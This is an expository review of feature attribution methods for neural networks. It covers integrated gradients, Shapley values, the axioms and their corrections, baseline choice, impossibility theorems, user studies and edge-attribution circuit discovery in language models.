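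A program approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points are usually enough to come within 5%, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. Efficiency requires the scores to add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′), so if they don't, the user should add more points. Errors that cancel each other out still pass this check.

Integrated gradients also helped reveal a design flaw in a network that predicts whether a molecule will be active against a target such as a protein. The method gave several atoms identical scores even though they had different neighbours. Further investigation showed that the network never fully combined its information about atoms with its information about pairs of atoms.

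### Other paths from baseline to input

A path method follows a path from the baseline to the input and adds up, for each feature, the gradient with respect to that feature times the feature's movement. The proof of efficiency works for any path, not just a straight line, so the attributions always have the same total, but how that total is divided among the features depends on the path.

For *f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *x*₁ · *x*₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the gradient with respect to *x*₁ is *x*₂, and the gradient with respect to *x*₂ is *x*₁. Along the straight line, both features rise together from 0 to 1, so each scores ½. If *x*₁ rises to 1 before *x*₂ leaves 0, *x*₁ scores 0 and *x*₂ scores 1. Lerma and Lucas describe the scores geometrically, with the score of *x*₁ as the area under the path in the unit square and the score of *x*₂ as the area above it. The curve *x*₂ = *x*₁²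 therefore gives *x*₁ a score of ⅓ and *x*₂ a score of ⅔.

If absent features take their baseline values, Shapley values are the average over all routes that move one feature at a time. For *x*₁ · *x*₂ this average is also ½ each. For *x*₁² · *x*₂ the two methods differ:

- Integrated gradients gives *x*₁ the integral of 2α², which is ⅔, and gives *x*₂ the integral of α², which is ⅓.
- Under Shapley's rule, whichever feature moves second earns the whole 1, so each averages ½.

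With a zero baseline, integrated gradients divides a product of powers in proportion to the exponents, so for *x*₁¹⁰⁰ · *x*₂ the first feature gets 100/101 of the output. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025) consider this division fair and equal shares naive. But the earlier defence of equal shares for a product also applies here, at least if one thinks of features as present or absent.

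Sundararajan and Najmi show that integrated gradients is also a Shapley value, for a game in which each feature changes gradually from its baseline value to its input value. They divide each feature's change into *m* small steps, treat every step as a separate player, and calculate Shapley values. As *m* grows, nearly all random orders of the steps stay close to the straight line from baseline to input, and for smooth functions the sum of the Shapley values for a feature's steps approaches its integrated gradients score.

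The straight-line path used by integrated gradients has a practical advantage for images. With a black baseline, it passes through dimmed copies of the picture, while Shapley's routes pass through patchworks of black and original pixels. This advantage doesn't settle which method divides credit correctly. For min(*x*₁, *x*₂) at (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to *x*₁, the smaller value, while Shapley's rule gives each feature ½. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between these results "somewhat subjective".

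### The uniqueness claim and its repair

Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley introduced the straight-line rule in 1974 for economies with so many participants that they are easier to treat as a continuum. Economists then applied it to cost sharing, where *x* lists what each participant demands, *f*(*x*) is the total cost and the baseline is zero demand. By the 1980s they had several proofs that only this rule satisfies certain axioms.

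Instead of relying on those proofs, Sundararajan and colleagues made two claims that are false as stated. They first argued that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, linearity, efficiency and the null player axiom, citing a cost-sharing theorem that Eric Friedman published in 2004. They then argued that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry.

Friedman's theorem applies to costs that never fall when demand rises, and to cost shares that are never negative. A network's output can fall when a feature increases, so its attributions must be allowed to be negative, which also permits paths that double back. Lundstrom and colleagues give an example with the function *x*₁ · *x*₂, baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0). A path that detours through (0, 1) and (1, 1) satisfies all four axioms but gives *x*₁ a score of 1 and *x*₂ a score of −1, although the output is 0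 at both ends and *x*₂ finishes where it started. Friedman's theorem allows only monotone paths, on which no feature reverses direction, and averages of such paths. In this example, these all give both features a score of 0.

They repaired the claim by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, under which no feature may get a negative score if moving features from the baseline towards the input never lowers the output. The methods that satisfy this axiom together with linearity, efficiency and the null player axiom are exactly the averages of monotone path methods. The proof adds a steep linear function to the model so that the sum never decreases. Friedman's theorem then applies to the sum, and linearity allows the linear function's scores to be subtracted afterwards.

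Lerma and Lucas refuted the second claim. Symmetry preservation applies only when two features have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, so the path may curve in every other case. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a rule whose path from (0, 0) to (1, ½) moves *x*₁ at constant speed while *x*₂ follows ½ · *t*^¼, where *t* runs from 0 to 1. For the product *x*₁ · *x*₂, this path attributes 0.4 to *x*₁ and 0.1 to *x*₂, while the straight line attributes 0.25 to each. Lerma and Lucas objected only to the proof of uniqueness. They considered such paths artificial and saw no reason to abandon straight lines.

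Sundararajan and Najmi had meanwhile tried to reduce every attribution problem to a pair of cost-sharing problems. They used this reduction to support uniqueness results for integrated gradients and for their own baseline version of Shapley values. Lundstrom and colleagues found a counterexample to the reduction, a rule for a single feature that gives every change the wrong sign. Requiring non-decreasing positivity excludes that rule and repairs the reduction.

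Lundstrom and Razaviyayn proved four characterisations of integrated gradients. In the table, "all methods" means any rule that takes a model, an input and a baseline and returns one number per feature. Analytic functions are functions that equal their Taylor series near every point. The results for ReLU networks apply wherever integrated gradients is defined.

| Axioms | Unique among | Models |
|---|---|---|
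| Symmetry preservation, independence from units | Methods that follow one monotone path | Analytic functions and ReLU networks |
| Linearity, efficiency, independence from units, non-decreasing positivity, proportionality | All methods | Analytic functions and ReLU networks |
| Linearity, efficiency, null player, symmetric monotonicity | All methods | Analytic functions; also ReLU networks if one adds non-decreasing positivity |
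| Division of products by exponent, continuity under Taylor approximation | All methods | Analytic functions |

In full, the third result is that a method for analytic functions satisfies linearity, efficiency, the null player axiom and symmetric monotonicity if and only if it is integrated gradients. Symmetric monotonicity is about a feature's score per unit, which is its score divided by its distance from the baseline. If one model's gradient with respect to feature *j* is at least as large as another model's gradient with respect to feature *i* everywhere between baseline and input, then *j* must score at least as much per unit in the first model as *i* does in the second. A feature at its baseline value scores 0.

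The model *x*₁² · *x*₂ at (1, 1), with a zero baseline, shows how these axioms allow only one attribution. Its gradient with respect to *x*₂ is *x*₁², which is also the gradient of the model *x*₁³/3 with respect to *x*₁. That second model uses only *x*₁, so *x*₁ must receive its whole change of ⅓. By symmetric monotonicity, *x*₂ must also receive ⅓ in the original model. The original model's total change is 1, so efficiency leaves ⅔ for *x*₁. The full proof extends this reasoning to all polynomials and then approximates other functions with polynomials.

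Integrated gradients and Shapley values both satisfy linearity, efficiency, the null player axiom and non-decreasing positivity, so the choice between them depends on less familiar axioms such as proportionality. Proportionality requires the scores to be proportional to the features' values when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. For (*x*₁ + *x*₂)³ at (5, 1), integrated gradients gives 180 and 36, a ratio of 5 to 1, while Shapley's rule gives 170 and 46. Proportionality is natural when investors share a return on pooled money. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that it seems less natural for the features of a model, and they doubt that a single best attribution method exists.

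These corrections have had a limited effect on practice. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025), which proposes curved paths, still cites the 2017 theorem as proof that integrated gradients is the only path method that satisfies symmetry for every function. Methods with curved paths often fit the path to the model. In *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021), for example, Kapishnikov and colleagues choose points where the gradient is low, to reduce noise, and prove that their method preserves symmetry. Fitting the path to the model generally violates linearity, because the path for the sum of two models can differ from the path for each model.

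### The baseline remains a choice

All these theorems hold for any baseline, so none of them helps a user pick one. The choice matters because of the factor (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ), which gives a score of 0 to every feature that equals its baseline value, however the network uses it. With a black baseline, the black parts of a killer whale get no credit for the label "killer whale". *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), by Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, gives a medical example. If the baseline for blood sugar is 0, a patient's blood sugar of 0 gets a score of 0, although such a level would be fatal.

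Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a baseline that the network scores near zero and that carries no signal, such as a black image. A near-zero score alone isn't enough, because an imperceptible change can make a picture of a microscope score zero for "elephant". With that picture as the baseline, the attributions would partly describe the microscope. For text they used a vector of zeros, which they found works well even though it corresponds to no actual word.

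Sturmfels and colleagues compared several alternatives on an image classifier:

- The valid image farthest from the input leaves no pixel unchanged, but it contains a lot of information about the input, so it hardly represents absence.
- A blurred copy removes detail in a way that people find intuitive. It favours pixels that differ from their neighbours, because smooth areas barely change when blurred.
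- Random noise favours no particular colour, but some pixels will match the input by chance and score close to 0.

Averaging the scores over many baselines reduces the effect of chance matches. Expected gradients, a method from Erion and colleagues, draws the baselines from the training data. The scores then add up to the output minus the average output over those baselines. Lundstrom and colleagues show that the other axioms also have counterparts. The calculation needs more samples, and the user has to choose a distribution of baselines instead of a single image.

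Sturmfels and colleagues observed that, with a black baseline, the network's output rises steeply near the start of the line and then levels off. As a result, much of the attribution comes from very dark copies of the picture. Sarpong and Commey warn that the early part of a path from a zero baseline lies outside the training data, where training does not constrain the gradients. Many of the scores may therefore reflect how the network handles pictures unlike any it was trained on.

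*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) measures how much the choice of baseline can matter. On 500 images, integrated gradients scored 0.156 with a black baseline, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy (higher is better). Guided integrated gradients scored 0.254 with a black baseline and 0.288 with a blurred one. Replacing the black baseline with either alternative improved the original method more than adopting the guided path did. However, the benchmark depends on an assumption about what a missing pixel looks like, so these scores don't establish that blurring is right in general. In a similar test, Sturmfels and colleagues found that the blurred baseline did especially well when the test removed pixels by blurring them.

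Some researchers have tried to remove the need to choose a baseline. In *Attribution in Scale and Space* (2020), Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan follow a path that gradually sharpens a blurred version of the image, so the user doesn't supply a baseline. But this method always represents absence as loss of detail. *FRInGe* (2026) describes other attempts, which average over baselines, construct sets of them or weight the candidates.

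An explicit baseline also makes the user's question clear, which *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) counts as an advantage. But the paper warns that the average of many variables may be a state that never occurs in nature, which is a problem for a model trained only on states that do.

For medical data, *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) argues for a counterfactual baseline, such as the same patient's scan without the disease. It proves that if the baseline differs from the input only in the features that cause the prediction, those features get all the credit. The proof is short because unchanged features always score 0. But such a baseline is hard to construct, because it requires knowing which features are the causes, and that is much of what a doctor would want to learn from the attribution.

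## Do attributions that satisfy the axioms answer users' questions?

Suppose a bank's model checks loan applications for two faults and outputs 1 for "reject" and 0 for "accept". One version of the model (AND) rejects an applicant only if both faults are present, while another (OR) rejects anyone with at least one fault. Both versions reject an applicant with both faults. If the baseline is an application without faults, each fault has a Shapley value of ½ in both versions, because adding the faults one at a time changes the output from 0 to 1 at the second fault in AND and at the first in OR, and each fault comes first in half of the orderings. But the applicant can get the loan by fixing either fault under AND and must fix both under OR.

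Any method that satisfies symmetry and efficiency, not just Shapley's formula, gives ½ and ½ in both cases. The two faults are interchangeable in both versions, so symmetry requires equal scores, and efficiency requires the scores to add up to 1. Integrated gradients gives the same scores for the smooth versions *x*₁ · *x*₂ and *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *x*₁ · *x*₂. The plain gradient at (1, 1) does distinguish them, since it is (1, 1) for the first and (0, 0) for the second. Integrated gradients was designed to avoid zero gradients, but here zero is the right answer for someone who wants to know whether a small change to one feature would help.

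### What a user can infer from a score

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) show in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the problem is general. They treat the use of an attribution as a hypothesis test. The user wants to know how the model behaves near an input, such as whether slightly higher savings would raise or lower an applicant's credit rating. To answer, the user applies a rule to the attributions alone, such as answering "raise" whenever savings have a positive score.

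The rule's sensitivity is the probability that it gives the answer "raise" when that is correct, and its specificity is the probability that it gives the answer "lower" when that is correct. Both are worst-case probabilities over the models the user might be facing. Someone who ignores the attributions and answers "raise" 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. The two add up to 1 for every way of guessing, so a useful rule needs a sum greater than 1.

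No rule can exceed 1 if the attribution method satisfies efficiency and linearity, as SHAP and integrated gradients do, and two assumptions hold:

- The possible models are flexible enough that their behaviour near the input doesn't restrict their behaviour far from it. Neural networks easily meet this condition.
- The baseline lies, at least in part, outside the neighbourhood that the question is about.

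The proof first shows that any attribution is compatible with any local behaviour. Suppose the applicant has savings of 10 (in thousands) and the baseline is 0. Near 10, the model's rating is 50 and rises by 1 for each additional thousand. If savings are the only feature, efficiency requires their score to be 50 minus the rating at 0. The score is therefore +30 if the model gives a rating of 20 at 0, and −30 if it gives 80. The second model's rating has to fall somewhere between savings of 0 and 9, but the two models are identical near 10.

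With several features, one can add a function to the model that depends only on savings, is zero near 10, and takes any chosen value at 0. By linearity, the new scores are the old ones plus the scores for the added function. Integrated gradients, and SHAP with independent filling, assign the added function's whole change to savings. Repeating this for each feature produces any desired list of scores without changing the model near the input.

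Any list of scores can come from a model for which "raise" is correct or from another for which "lower" is correct. The user's rule depends only on the scores, so it answers "raise" with the same probability *p* in both cases. Its sensitivity is therefore at most *p* and its specificity at most 1 − *p*, which is no better than guessing.

Efficiency causes the problem because it requires the scores to add up to the whole difference between the model's output at the input and its output at a distant baseline. A flexible model's output at the baseline gives no information about its slope at the input. The theorem doesn't apply to linear models because their slope is the same everywhere, so dividing a feature's score by the feature's distance from the baseline gives the exact slope.

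SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy the axioms in question, but the theorem shows that certain questions cannot be answered reliably from their scores. Sarpong and Commey misread it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) recommends dropping efficiency and sensitivity as too restrictive and keeping only linearity. It defines attributions for simple functions that output 1 inside some region and 0 outside it, then combines them to explain a full model. This removes one of the theorem's conditions, but people then have to agree on the right attributions for the simple functions.

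*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a different limit, which applies when features are strongly correlated. If two features carry nearly the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies on the first, and the next run may produce a model that relies on the second. A feature ranking that is faithful to each model will then change between runs. A stable ranking must either be unfaithful to some of the models or leave the two features unranked.

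### How typical is the worst case?

Sensitivity and specificity refer to the least favourable model, so the theorem could be true but matter little in practice. Training might rarely produce a network whose rating falls between 0 and 9 and rises at 10. Bilodeau and colleagues respond with experiments, and they also prove that for one simple class of models, the attribution has the wrong sign 25% to 50% of the time.

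A toy calculation gives the same range. It divides the line from the baseline to the input into equal pieces and gives the model a random slope on each piece, as likely to be positive as negative. The attribution has the sign of the average slope, but the user wants the sign of the last slope. With two pieces, these signs disagree a quarter of the time, when the slopes have opposite signs and the first is steeper. With ten pieces and normally distributed slopes, they disagree about 40% of the time, and the rate approaches 50% as the number of pieces grows. Trained networks are probably less erratic, so the experiments are more informative.

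Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested attribution methods on two tasks. One was recourse, which means determining whether changing a feature would improve the user's outcome. The other was detecting whether a network depends on a spurious feature, one with no real connection to the answer. SHAP and integrated gradients often did little better than guessing. The comparison also included three methods that the theorem doesn't cover: plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input.

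These results suggest that the theorem matters in practice, but they only concern questions about the model's behaviour near the input. Some users instead want to know why an applicant's rating differs from the average. With the average as the baseline, that difference is what the scores divide up. A user with a local question can also choose a baseline closer to the input. In the example above, a baseline of 9.5 for savings gives a score of +0.5 in both models, which correctly indicates a rising rating.

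### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend specifying the task first and then running the model on relevant inputs. To find out whether higher savings would help an applicant, a tester can raise the savings and check the new rating. If the question covers a range of cases, the tester can sample them. For example, if changing a feature alters the model's output in at least 5% of those cases, a random sample of 60 will include at least one such case with a probability of more than 95%. Unlike the attribution, this test becomes more reliable with each additional run.

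The advice assumes that the user has a definite question. Many people look at attributions because they don't yet know what to ask, and nobody can test every combination of thousands of pixels. It is reasonable to use attributions to suggest hypotheses, then query the model directly to check them. In the chemistry example described earlier, suspicious integrated gradients scores prompted the investigation that found the network's flaw.

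Sometimes the choice of baseline can tailor an attribution to the user's question. A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the input that would get a different decision, such as a rejected loan application with its faults corrected. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) uses such a counterfactual as the baseline for SHAP. If the decision is yes or no and every change in the counterfactual is needed to reverse it, the symmetry axiom requires equal credit for all the changed features.

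In the opening example, this baseline does distinguish the two models. Under OR, the counterfactual has to correct both faults, and each scores ½. Under AND, correcting one fault is enough, and that fault scores 1 while the other scores 0. However, the applicant could have got the answer from the counterfactual alone, so the Shapley values add nothing.

### Randomised weights and retrained networks

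Researchers were testing attribution methods by experiment years before the theorem. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) reasoned that an explanation of a trained network should change if the network loses what it has learned. They replaced the weights with random numbers, either progressively through all the layers or in a single layer, and compared the heatmaps before and after. In a second test, they compared a normal network with one trained on shuffled labels.

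*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) recounts the discovery that guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM produce attractive heatmaps that are largely independent of both the network's weights and its training data. This discovery was valuable because people had been judging heatmaps by how sensible they looked, and a map that traces a bird's outline looks sensible whatever the network does.

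But the results depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used constructed pictures that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed the test on these pictures. If a picture contains a single object, a trained network and one with random weights may both respond to it, so similar heatmaps don't prove that the method ignores the network.

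*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker and colleagues, 2018) addressed the problem that had led Sundararajan and colleagues to rely on axioms, which was that altered pictures are unlike those the network was trained on. In its test, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), researchers delete the highest-scoring pixels from both the training and test images, then train a new network on the altered training images. If the new network does badly, the deleted pixels held information that it couldn't get from the remaining ones.

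Integrated gradients did badly in several such tests. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) remarks that the method satisfies its axioms but is poor at highlighting the features that contribute most. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), retrained networks lost accuracy on a set of small photographs only after researchers had deleted the 70% of pixels that integrated gradients or Deep SHAP ranked highest. Grad-CAM, which produces coarse, smooth heatmaps, did much better.

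Part of that gap probably comes from the test. When the 2021 researchers smoothed the heatmaps of one of their own methods, its results rose to the level of Grad-CAM's. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that the test persistently favours blurry attributions. One likely reason is that a new network can fill in scattered missing pixels from their neighbours but can't fill in a large missing patch. Hooker and colleagues had noted that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is gone. Another problem is that retraining shows what a new network could learn from the remaining pixels, whereas the attribution was supposed to explain the original network.

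### Shortcuts and causal effects

People want heatmaps partly to catch networks that rely on a shortcut, such as a photographer's watermark that appears mostly on pictures of horses. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether heatmaps can do this. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same pictures. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats carried a watermark. In the second, half of each carried it, so it gave no hint about the label. The third had no watermarks.

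The first group of networks did learn the shortcut. They scored 0.92 on pictures with the same pattern of watermarks and 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the heatmaps hardly differed among the three groups. In all three, the watermarked area received about twice the average importance when a watermark was present and about the average when it was absent. Across the first two groups, the presence of a watermark explained 70% of the variation in the integrated gradients results, while its usefulness during training explained 2%. The other four methods tested, including a gradient-based version of SHAP, gave similar results.

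Clark and colleagues conclude that the methods respond mainly to conspicuous parts of the picture. When they reversed the colour coding, so that large numbers stood for dark pixels, integrated gradients gave the watermark less importance than before in the first two groups. This fits the formula, in which a pixel's score is proportional to its distance from the baseline.

Some of the attributions to the watermark may still be faithful to the network's function. Networks that had never seen a watermark scored 0.90 on clean pictures and 0.87 when half the pictures had one, so the watermark affected their outputs. But the user wanted to know whether the network had *learned* to treat the watermark as a sign of a dog, and the heatmaps were nearly useless for that. A direct test works much better, as the fall from 0.92 to 0.79 shows.

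Agreement between several methods is not a safe reason to trust their attributions. In a comparison of six methods that Sarpong and Commey cite, the typical rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) found that even methods that agree can miss the actual effects of the features they score. They used SHAP and integrated gradients to score how much features inside GPT-2 Small, an early language model, contributed to judging a film review positive or negative. Then they altered the features one at a time and measured how far the model's next word shifted between "wonderful" and "awful".

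Three attribution methods correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80. SHAP and integrated gradients each correlated at only 0.28 with the size of the measured effects, and neither predicted their direction. In a second experiment, the researchers edited sentences so that they knew which features had changed. The attributions were fairly good at identifying these features when the edit added an emotional phrase (0.79, where 0.5 is chance), but no better than chance when it deleted an emotional word (0.52).

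This study doesn't isolate the faults of the attribution methods, because the scores explained a small classifier trained on the features, while the interventions measured the language model's own behaviour. If the classifier and the language model use the features differently, even a perfect explanation of the classifier would fail this test. But people who interpret language models with such classifiers run the same risk.

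### What people do with attributions

A faithful attribution must still convey something to its reader. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, measured this with a task for which they knew the correct explanation. Each picture showed a random curve of 200 points with a peak or a valley added at a random place, and a simulated AI classified the curve by which one it contained.

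The rest of the curve had peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants needed help to find the one that mattered. A heatmap marked its location, and the researchers set the heatmap's accuracy at 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, 200 participants tried to predict the AI's classifications.

With fully correct heatmaps, participants predicted 69% of the classifications, where guessing would give 50%. The figures for the less accurate heatmaps were 63%, 54% and 53%. Correct attributions therefore helped, mainly because some participants did very well, while others stayed near chance. People reading a heatmap still have to work out what matters in the highlighted area, and only 14 of the 51 participants who saw fully correct heatmaps could name the pattern that the AI used.

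People do better when the highlighted region is something they recognise. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) showed 43 participants photographs with everything masked except the parts that an attribution method had selected, and asked them to guess the object. They were right 82% to 92% of the time, depending on the method, so the methods do select recognisable parts of objects. But a program that outlined the main object would also do well on this test, without explaining anything about the network.

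Better decisions are also ambiguous evidence that attributions answer users' questions. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analysed an experiment in which people tried to detect deceptive texts. Heatmaps from LIME improved their decisions, but so did heatmaps that highlighted words at random. At least some of the benefit must have come from something other than the information in the scores.

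In the most realistic of these studies, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, reviewed cases with either no explanation or one of eight versions of Shapley values, which differed in how they filled in absent features. Across 3,735 reviews, no version reliably improved accuracy, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest gain or loss.

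Several versions did make people more confident. Conditioning raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 58%, and using the average case as the baseline raised them by 49%. Confidence without accuracy is dangerous in fraud review, where the human's job is to catch the model's mistakes. The usual computational measures of a good explanation, such as how quickly the prediction degrades when the top features are removed, did not predict which versions people would find clear. Filling in each absent feature independently of the others made explanations clearer to the analysts, while a baseline of zeros made them more confusing.

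## Attribution inside language models

Researchers also attribute a language model's outputs to its internal parts, because knowing which words in a prompt mattered doesn't explain what the model did with them. Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones, and a block of neurons called an MLP. Every head and block adds its output to a running total that all later parts take as input. This connects each part to every later part, and even GPT-2 small has 32,491 of these connections, which are called edges.

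A circuit is a small set of a model's parts and edges that accounts for its behaviour on one task. A popular task is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". Researchers pair this sentence with a corrupted one in which the second "John" becomes "Sally", so that nothing in the sentence favours "Mary" over "John". They then run the model on the original sentence but give every edge outside the circuit its value from the corrupted one. If the model still favours "Mary" over "John" as strongly as before, the circuit is faithful.

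The corrupted sentence is the baseline, and it largely determines what the circuit explains. The original and corrupted sentences both call for a name, so the circuit has to include the parts of the model that work out which name, but can leave out the parts that recognise that a name is needed.

### Activation patching and its approximations

Activation patching measures the importance of a single edge. Researchers replace the edge's value with the one from the corrupted sentence, let the rest of the model recompute, and record how far the preference for "Mary" falls. This takes one model run per edge for each pair of sentences.

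Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Neel Nanda introduced in 2023, estimates all these effects with two forward runs and one gradient calculation. For an edge from part *u* to part *v*, the score is

(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL(s)

Here *z*ᵤ and *z*′ᵤ are the outputs of *u* on the original and corrupted sentences, and *L* is a loss that rises as the preference for "Mary" falls. The gradient is with respect to the input of *v*, at the original sentence *s*. It can be zero even if the edge matters a lot. Integrated gradients corrects this problem for input features.

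Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, applied the same correction to edges. Their method, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over *m* blends of the two sentences:

(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥL(s′ + (k/m)(s − s′))

The sum runs from *k* = 1 to *m*, and *s* and *s*′ now stand for the lists of numbers that encode the words, because words can't be blended. When patching moves *x* from 2 to 0 in the earlier function that levels off at *x* = 1, the output falls by 1, but EAP predicts no change. With *m* = 5, the gradients at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2 are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.4 and *x* falls by 2, so EAP-IG predicts that the output falls by 0.8. Hanna and colleagues also use five steps.

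EAP-IG does not inherit the axioms. When the input moves in a straight line, the values inside the network generally follow curves, so the scores may not add up to the total effect. Researchers borrowed the fix for zero gradients from integrated gradients, and the uniqueness theorem played no part in that.

EAP-IG improved on EAP on several tasks. When GPT-2 small had to make a verb agree with its subject, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they contained 1,000 edges, partly because EAP scored an essential edge from the input to the first MLP too low, which EAP-IG did not. But on the "Mary" task, circuits from exact patching quickly recovered more than 80% of the model's preference, while both gradient methods levelled off at about 60%. EAP-IG's advantage came from ranking the few most important edges better, since its estimates of individual patching effects were not consistently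 more accurate than EAP's.

### Benchmark results

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a shared benchmark for such methods. It asks each method for circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the edges upwards, and calculates each circuit's faithfulness:

f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

The measure *m* is how strongly the model favors the right answer, and "nothing" means every part has its corrupted value. A circuit that matches the model scores 1. The benchmark then plots faithfulness against circuit size. CPR is the area under the curve, so higher is better. CMD is the area between the curve and the line at 1, so 0 is best.

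The table gives results for GPT-2 and the small model Qwen-2.5 on the "Mary" task and on simple multiple-choice questions. The CMD scores for exact patching come from Mueller and colleagues. The other scores come from a competition described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025). The hybrid ensemble, an entry in that competition, averages the scores of three EAP variants and a learned pruning method.

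| Method | CMD: "Mary", GPT-2 | CMD: "Mary", Qwen | CMD: choice, Qwen | CPR: "Mary", GPT-2 | CPR: "Mary", Qwen | CPR: choice, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | – | – | – |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 |

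Averaging gradients clearly improves CPR, but its effect on CMD depends on the task. On hard school science questions with Llama-3.1, the larger model, EAP had a slightly better CMD than EAP-IG (0.18 against 0.22; lower is better).

Exact patching does surprisingly badly on Qwen, given that the other methods were designed to approximate it. This may be partly because Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples, since it takes more compute. It also tests edges one at a time, so if either of two heads can perform the same function, patching one of them changes nothing.

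In GPT-2, some attention heads normally copy the name "Mary" to the output, and backup heads take over if these main heads fail. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) examined both groups. Ordinary patching gave the main heads a score of 0.14 and the backups 0.74. With other downstream components also frozen so that they couldn't compensate, the scores were 1.16 and 0.60. The paper's method, JuntaLearner, therefore patches many components together. Shapley's formula also considers combinations, but it averages over all of them, whereas JuntaLearner searches for sets with large effects.

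The method at the top of the benchmark's leaderboard in September 2026 comes from *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), and it trains the scores directly instead of starting from axioms. Each training step picks a random number *k*, pushes all but roughly the *k* highest-scoring parts towards their corrupted values, and adjusts the scores to preserve the right answer. This follows the advice of Bilodeau and colleagues to optimise for the task. Arora and colleagues also prove that after one step of simple training, the expected scores are equivalent to a version of integrated gradients, so further training starts from roughly the older method's scores.

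Their average CPR was 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. A circuit that matched the model at every size would score 1. A score of 5.6 means that the circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the model does, presumably because they leave out parts that suppress it. Such circuits help identify what supports a behaviour but explain the whole model poorly. Arora and colleagues acknowledge this flaw in CPR, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues report that JuntaLearner beats the released Matryoshka circuits on CMD. According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), changing how a test removes the parts outside the circuit can also reverse the ranking of methods.

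### Should scores between layers add up?

*Interpretability*, a LessWrong forum post by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defends integrated gradients as a measure of how strongly a feature in one layer affects a feature in the next. It requires the measure to satisfy implementation invariance, linearity, efficiency and the null player axiom, and adds a fifth axiom about coordinates. The values in a hidden layer form a vector that can be described with any set of perpendicular axes. Under the fifth axiom, if one axis points from the baseline to the actual vector, that axis should get all the credit.

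The straight line satisfies this axiom because it never leaves that axis. Changing one neuron at a time leaves the axis, so that path can give credit to a direction that is zero at both ends. The post concludes that only integrated gradients satisfies all five axioms. Its proof sketch relies on the broad reading of Friedman's theorem that Lundstrom and colleagues later corrected, so it needs the same correction. The fifth axiom is more convincing for the running total between layers than for neurons with a ReLU, because a ReLU acts on each neuron separately and so makes the neurons a natural set of axes.

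A commenter below the post doubted that anyone needs efficiency, thought that no sensible method could provide it, and saw no reason to care about the gradient at the baseline. Someone replied, without much confidence, that scores hardly count as attributions without some constraint like efficiency. Defenders also argued that integrated gradients requires less computation. Between two layers of 1,000 features each, testing every pair by removal takes about a million runs, while integrated gradients needs about a thousand gradient calculations for each step along the path.

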